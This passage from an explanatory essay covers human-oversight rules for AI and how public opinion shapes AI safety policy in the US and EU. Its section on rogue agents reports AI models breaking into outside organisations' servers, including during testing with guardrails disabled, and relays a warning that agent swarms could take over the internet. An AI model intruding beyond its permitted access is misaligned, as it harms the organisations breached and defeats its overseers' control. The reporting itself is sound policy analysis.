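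In October the governments agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. The 2016 wording therefore still applies.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 22 is mainly about decisions that no person takes. The EU's AI Act also covers AI that advises a person, if the system is "high-risk". This category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

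- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A stricter rule applies to AI that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches, a quarter get past both when their mistakes are independent, but half do when they make the same mistakes, such as on blurry photographs. Lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, border control and asylum cases, where someone could lose their freedom because of a false match.

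Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. It does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Awareness may not help much. In the experiments on chatbot advice, even people who were paid for correct answers and told immediately about each mistake followed most of the wrong advice. The problem also gets worse as AI improves, because reviewers get less practice at spotting errors.

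An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October. The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Until the rest are ready, a hospital or employer buying a high-risk system has to guess what will count as adequate oversight.

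### American state laws

American states have written narrower rules for particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law does not stop AI from approving care. That makes sense if wrongly refusing care, which may cause the patient lasting harm, is usually worse than wrongly approving it, which only costs the insurer money.

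But a doctor's signature doesn't prove that a doctor made the decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months using a simple computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's requirement to consider the individual patient is meant to prevent doctors from signing off on denials in bulk like this, but regulators can enforce it only if they can find out how long doctors spend and what they read.

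Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. Unlike Article 22, the law has no exception for clients who consent. An argument for the ban is that people in distress may be poorly placed to judge what they are consenting to. But the ban may keep out products designed and tested for therapy, while people who can't afford a therapist can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

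| Rule | What a person must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Reconsider an automated decision if the affected person asks | Afterwards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervise the system, with the power to override or stop it | While it operates |
| California's insurance law | Make any decision to refuse care as unnecessary | Before it takes effect |
| Illinois's therapy law | Provide the therapy | Throughout |

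### Do oversight rules work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people mostly lack: noticing when an algorithm is wrong, correcting its biases and giving its advice the right weight. In experiments, people often fail at all three, and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

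He also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems seem legitimate. If critics show that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, an agency can reply that a trained official makes the final decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores partly because judges were free to disagree with the scores. If judges rarely know when to disagree, that freedom protects defendants less than the court assumed. That freedom also moves the blame for mistakes from the people who chose the system to the people who have to use it.

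One reply is that overseers do more than look for errors. Suppose software refuses someone a loan because of a debt that belongs to another person with the same name. An employee who hears the appeal doesn't have to be better than the software at assessing credit, because the applicant has supplied a fact the software lacked. Green's evidence is much weaker against this kind of review than against asking officials to check every prediction. But few people may appeal. If the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 50 of them appeal and 40 win, the other 960 are still refused.

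People can also stop a system that has failed in an obvious way, even if they miss its subtler mistakes. A clerk might not notice that a benefit payment is 4 percent too low, but would probably notice if the software rejected every applicant in the city. A stop button is therefore worth keeping, but having someone there to press it is little reason to believe that individual decisions are correct.

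Green would place the burden on the institution instead of the individual official. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

An agency could get such evidence by testing its staff and the AI on old cases whose correct outcomes it knows. It would compare the AI alone, the staff alone and the two combined, and count how many of the AI's errors staff caught and how many of its correct answers they reversed. The test needs many AI errors to estimate precisely how often staff catch them. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain only about 20 errors. If staff catch 12 of those, their true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range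 narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. To get that many errors, the agency would have to collect or plant extra ones.

People may also be more alert during a test than during routine work. To address this, airports use software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could similarly insert some wrong recommendations into its daily work, provided it removed them before they affected anyone. Small agencies might not be able to afford this, but a national body could test a widely used system for all of them.

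### Utah's prescriptions and Waymo's freeways

Utah is testing an AI by gradually reducing human review. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions to patients who have not seen a doctor, as *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin.

| Stage | What the physician does | What an error would lead to |
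|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The physician can prevent the harm |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | The physician can correct the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Most individual errors may go unnoticed, but a pattern could show up |

Acne is a sensible place to start because a poor choice of cream usually causes no more than irritation or wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using it. The state can also end the pilot without much disruption, since doctors still routinely treat acne. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but doctors had chosen those treatments, whereas the AI in the new pilot makes the initial choice.

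These numbers of patients are large enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if they find none among the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. A dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500. That is tolerable for an AI that prescribes skin creams, but 500 patients would be far too few for one that prescribes blood thinners.

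The first stage would also be a better test if, for some patients, the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer. Reaching the 500th patient should count for little unless the results were good. A state that uses such stages should decide in advance how many errors would return the AI to an earlier stage.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where it had previously allowed them to drive, according to *Fortune*. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

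Waymo's comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers left out freeways, so its excellent record did not resolve this problem. California restricted the cars only on freeways, where the evidence was weak, and let them keep driving on roads where they had a good safety record. It also acted before anyone was hurt. Regulators who wait for deaths may wait through hundreds of millions of miles of driving, whereas near misses happen more often and can reveal a fault sooner. The drawback is that some passengers who would have taken a driverless car on a freeway will ride with a human driver instead, and nobody has good evidence yet on which is safer there.

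### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Governments have made their firmest promises to keep people in charge of decisions where a mistake would be irreversible, such as the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

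These are political statements, not treaties, and other countries would find it hard to check them, because the satellites used to count missile silos cannot show how much a general relies on software. A promise that a human will decide also means less if the human has ten minutes and gets most of the information from an AI. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, partly because it showed only a handful of them. An officer whose system has been right for 20 years might have no such reason to doubt it, so the word "informing" in the American commitment may matter as much as the promise about the final decision.

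There is less agreement about conventional weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on them requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon find targets within those limits. Defenders of this approach point out that a ship under attack by dozens of missiles cannot wait for a person to approve each shot. This argument is much stronger for shooting down missiles than for attacking people, who may be surrendering or may not be soldiers.

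No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so any country can block a result. In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution encouraging the group to finish its work, and five voted against it, including Russia and the United States.

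Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid a veto by negotiating it elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997, but the countries most likely to build these weapons might not join. Even so, the landmine ban made many armies outside it more reluctant to use mines. A similar stigma may be harder to create around autonomy, because a drone that needs human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

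### Programmes to raise trust and use

Lawmakers write rules to prevent overreliance, but many governments worry more that people use AI too little. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House described slow adoption as a bottleneck, blamed it partly on distrust and poor understanding, and called for a "try-first" culture in industry. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, while taking its risks into account. Britain said in January 2026 that it aimed to give ten million workers AI skills by 2030. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets the most explicit target, which is for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

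Greater use of AI can be an improvement. If a hospital ignores a tool that finds cancers its radiologists miss, its patients suffer from underreliance, and a programme that persuades the radiologists to try the tool could save lives. The White House's complaint about slow adoption in health care may well be right for some tools. But an adoption target counts good and bad reliance alike. Two hospitals where 90 percent of doctors use the same AI would both meet the target, even if doctors at one catch half of the AI's mistakes and doctors at the other accept everything.

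The same problem affects programmes that treat distrust as an obstacle. People who distrust an AI that nobody has tested on patients like them may be judging it correctly. A campaign that made them trust the AI more without making it more reliable would leave their trust less well calibrated. Training could help if it taught people when to doubt AI as well as how to use it. The US Department of Labor's 2026 framework for AI literacy includes evaluating AI's output, as well as finding uses for AI and writing good instructions.

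Rules for the US government's own use of AI come closer to calibrated trust. A White House budget office memo from April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, tells agencies to remove barriers to AI. But it also requires agencies to test any system with a large effect on people's rights or safety before using it, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, although their senior AI officials can grant waivers.

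Even with these requirements, the public has little basis for trust unless agencies publish the results. A veteran whose benefits depend partly on an AI would need to know how often it is wrong about claims like theirs, and how often staff catch the errors. Governments could also give agencies credit for abandoning tools that fail their tests, because a target that counts only adoption would make those agencies appear to be falling behind.

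## How public opinion reaches AI safety policy

More than eight in ten Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but Congress had not made any such standards compulsory by the November 2026 elections. People who distrust AI have had more success at blocking what they oppose. A broad coalition defeated a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and local voters across the country turned against data centres in 2026.

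Majorities often fail to get the laws they want on other subjects too. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with polls from 1981 to 2002. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. So a popular AI bill would probably face poor odds even if AI were an ordinary policy issue.

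### Routes from opinion to law

Voters can decide some questions directly through ballot measures, but the United States has no national ones. To change federal law, they have to elect someone, and they can't choose a candidate's view on AI separately from the candidate's views on taxes, immigration and other issues. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81 percent of likely voters in states with close Senate races preferred AI guardrails to no regulation, but that figure does not show how many would change their vote over the issue.

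Suppose 80 percent of voters want strict rules and 20 percent oppose them. If 2 in 100 supporters and 15 in 100 opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who backs strict rules gains 1.6 percent of the electorate and loses 3 percent. The candidate loses votes overall because opponents care more about the issue. Low salience among supporters is therefore one possible reason why popular AI rules do not become law.

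Organised opposition from industry can also keep public opinion from becoming policy. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that companies usually get their way when voters are not paying attention, because legislators then rely on the companies' expertise, and that they lose much of this advantage once an issue becomes prominent. AI investors and executives also spend heavily on elections. In 2025 some of them launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

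Competition with China could lead politicians to block AI safety rules even if voters are paying attention and no company objects.

Prominent people can put an idea on the agenda by signing a statement, and an incident can do it faster. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years trying to tighten American drug law, and by the summer of 1962 his opponents had weakened his bill. Then newspapers reported on thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a stronger law within three months.

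### The defeat of the ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. It included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. AI companies feared that such regulation would hold back the technology. Under the Senate's version, a state that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. State attorneys general, legislators from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

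The vote to remove the moratorium matched public opinion, but public opinion may not have decided it. In a poll that Eichen and colleagues ran that April, 58 percent of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI, including majorities in both parties. But many proposals with more support have failed, and few voters can have followed one clause in a bill of several hundred pages. The margin also exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost.

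Governors and attorneys general probably mattered more than voters did. The moratorium would have reduced their power, and they could call their senators whether or not the public was paying attention. Opponents also had the easier task, because they needed to defeat the moratorium in only one chamber.

Supporters tried again but failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill in December 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By then California had passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed its own in December.

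In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a federal AI framework that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

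In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws without putting much in their place. A year later, negotiators were offering national safety rules in exchange for overriding the states. The defeat seems to have led them to offer more, though the events of that summer probably contributed too.

### Rogue agents and a "morally binding" accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). People had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so those incidents are weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

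More disclosures followed in September. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) collects news reports that OpenAI agents had also broken into the portal of Australia's public health system and accessed the websites of two US government bodies. OpenAI learned of the Australian case in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It had not noticed the US cases until outside researchers found them. Görgen is a harsh critic of the companies, but these details come from outlets such as CNN and *Fortune*.

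ABC7 New York reports that on 12 September Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could become able to take over the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. He called for slower development, independent evaluators with permanent access to AI companies, government regulation, and coordination among countries, including authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

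So two of the leading companies were asking for rules. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. They were more willing to regulate AI than before, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. By the last week of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

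The president was against legislation. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. Later that day he signed a voluntary commitment with Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describe its four steps. Each company would:

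- adopt internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment
- give staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems
- hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work
- have a committee of its board review the findings

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a penalty for breaking it, and the auditors would report to the companies' own boards rather than a public authority. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies were already taking some of the accord's four steps or had promised to. Still, the signatories left open writing the steps into law later, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

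Trump cited competition with China as his reason for resisting limits. He told reporters that the race to develop AI would have a winner and a loser, and he was reluctant to cooperate much with China because the United States was ahead. But the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

Competition with China doesn't explain well why these particular steps are voluntary. If the companies do what they promised, a law requiring the same audits would hardly slow them down more than the accord does. It would mainly constrain a company that broke its promise. Supporters of the accord can reply that laws are hard to revise and that legislators tend to add to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach.

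Low salience explains even less, since warnings about AI had been in the news for weeks. These warnings seem to have affected politicians more than the public, because the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was no higher in September than in March. The comparison with 1962 also suggests that AI legislation lacked conditions that had helped Kefauver. His bill was well advanced, the president was willing to sign it, and thousands of children had been injured, whose photographs shocked the public. In September 2026 Congress had rival drafts, the president was hostile, and the known victims were organisations.

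### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Federal agencies can sometimes act without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, investigated AI companies in 2026. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI.

The FTC could give voluntary promises some legal force. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers, and the FTC has often pursued companies for breaking their privacy promises. But consumer law is an indirect way to prevent a catastrophe. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and the risk of an investigation gives companies a reason to promise less.

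Private lawsuits could also shape policy. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. A court could decide who is liable for such incidents before Congress does.

### The votes against data centres

In November 2026, voters in some places rejected data centres in local ballot measures. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Most ballots did not include data centre regulation, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the places that voted on them may not be typical. But exit polls found large majorities against building data centres in voters' own communities, according to CBS News'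 *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Data centres also affected elections for office. PBS News reports that Democrats who took a hard line on them won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) adds that anger about data centres helped Democrats win Congress, while super PACs that favoured faster AI development struggled to win races despite their spending. Democrats won in so many unlikely places that other causes must have contributed, and nobody can say how many seats data centres decided.

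More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that AI has become a salient issue. But the question combines two subjects, so voters worried about their well water and voters worried about superintelligence would have given the same answer. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the exit polls as being only about data centres.

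People can vote on a data centre more easily than on an AI model because a data centre has a fixed location, its neighbours bear many of the burdens, and a town can refuse permission. The argument that slowing AI development would help China get ahead is also weak in a town meeting, because the company can build in the next county. But since companies can build elsewhere, these votes may do little for AI safety. If a company needs 10 sites and has 40 to choose from, 30 towns can refuse and it can still build all 10. Refusals cause delays and raise costs, but for careful and reckless developers alike.

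Companies can also answer complaints about bills and water without making AI safer. Trump said that executives at the September meeting agreed to give more money to local schools or to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular". But some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about safety, since fewer voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey wanted to ban a data centre if its AI systems had to meet safety requirements.

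Politicians noticed the results. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, released a letter telling the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the party had two years to deliver on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He mentioned entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophic risk, but his proposals went far beyond data centres. They included independent evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological threats, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Voters' anger about electricity bills may therefore have strengthened the case for rules those voters had never thought about.

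One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, published a plan that would require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wants to change Senate procedure so that powerful companies cannot stall a bill indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

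Passing a law will still be hard. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. A bargain that also overrode state laws might attract more Republicans, but it would lose some Democratic votes.

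### Which explanation fits the cases?

None of the three explanations fits every case.

| | Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Data-centre votes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Low | High | High |
| AI industry | Mostly wanted the ban | Divided over a slowdown | Wanted the data centres |
| China | An argument for the ban | Trump's main argument against limits | Little use in a local vote |
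| What the majority needed | To block a change | To pass a federal law | To win a local vote |
| Result | The Senate dropped the ban | Voluntary promises | Local voters rejected data centres |

The majority won in 2025 and did worse in September 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if low salience were the main obstacle. Industry lobbying also failed to save the moratorium or the data centres, although companies have surely stopped other bills so early that hardly anyone heard of them. The moratorium and data centre fights are well known partly because something happened, so they are likely to understate how often lobbying works.

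The number of people each side had to persuade fits the results better. Opponents of the moratorium had to win over only one chamber of Congress, and opponents of a data centre only one town. Supporters of a federal safety law need both chambers and either the president's approval or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 despite lobbying from many of the same companies and competition from China, which also suggests that American institutions are part of the explanation. But Europe has few leading AI companies of its own, so it had less to lose from regulation.

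### A prohibition until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

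Under these terms, scientists could veto a system that most of them thought unsafe, and the public could veto one it did not want. But the signatories did not say how to measure scientific or public approval. Support for a temporary ban varies greatly with the alternative pollsters offer, so a government could easily find a question that gave the answer it wanted. A referendum would be harder to manipulate, but people in other countries would bear the risk without a veto.

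Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have drafted a treaty to implement such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitored those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Countries would enforce the treaty by tracking AI chips, since a large training run needs thousands of them. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

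The argument about China is much stronger against a halt than against audits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want a joint halt, but accept that the political will for one does not yet exist. They have written the treaty anyway so that it will be ready if leaders change their minds, much as Kefauver's bill was ready when the thalidomide story broke.

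The statement has not led to a ban, but it may have made one easier to discuss. A year later, a senator proposed considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. But many AI executives were calling for a slowdown by then, so it is hard to know how much the signatures contributed.

### How much weight public opinion deserves

The gap between opinion and law is a problem only if the public's opinion should count. Most people know little about AI. Engineers, rather than voters, decide how strong an aircraft's wings must be because this makes passengers safer.

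Public pressure can also make people less safe. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors in response to public alarm. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution, mainly from coal plants that replaced the reactors, killed about 1,100 people a year. A public frightened by a rogue AI agent might similarly demand a ban on useful medical AI while ignoring a less dramatic danger.

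Experts may also notice a danger before the public does. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, began refusing to approve thalidomide because she thought the manufacturer's evidence was inadequate. She kept it off the American market for more than a year before most Americans had heard of it. But the agency got much stronger powers only after the public learned of the danger. So even when there is a good case for deferring to experts, the public still has a role in deciding what authority they have.

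A government that wants to defer to AI experts first has to choose among them, because they disagree about the risks. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Many of those who know the most about advanced models also work for the companies that sell them.

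Even if experts agreed on the risks of an AI system, that would not settle whether to build it. Suppose they all thought that building it carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and a 50 percent chance of curing most cancers. A cancer patient might want to build it, while the parent of a healthy child might not. Neither would need to understand how the system worked to have a reasonable opinion about the trade-off. Experts are better placed to estimate the risk, but they have no special claim to decide how much of it other people should accept.

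A citizens' assembly is one way to combine expert knowledge with public judgment. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting for age, sex and education so that the group resembles the population. Members hear and question experts who disagree with one another, then deliberate and vote on recommendations. Writing in *Noema* in September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. She had argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large group of people who think in different ways can make better decisions than a few very able people who think alike.

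A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet shows how a group can outperform its members. If each of 101 people has a 55 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 45 percent, that figure falls to 16 percent. Hearing from experts could raise members' chances above 50 percent, but it could also make their errors less independent, since one persuasive witness might mislead most of them. Whoever chooses the witnesses therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

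Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record of changing the law. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. In France, 150 citizens spent about nine months preparing 149 proposals on climate change, many of which the government later weakened or dropped. The French proposals mostly depended on ministers and legislators rather than voters. An American assembly on AI would have the same difficulty, because Congress and the president would have to agree to its proposals.

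After nine months, the systems an assembly had studied might also be out of date. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents covered only the next six months to a year. An assembly would be better suited to lasting questions, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who have not agreed to it. A regulator could then apply the answer to each new model.

Legislators could make expert advice easier to check by holding public hearings, without waiting for an assembly. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, conducted much of the chamber's work on AI behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead an advocacy group on AI policy, call this a consequential mistake and want the next leader to hold hearings in public. A public hearing gives a scientist who knows that an executive's claim is wrong a chance to hear it and object, though witnesses might speak more frankly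 in private.
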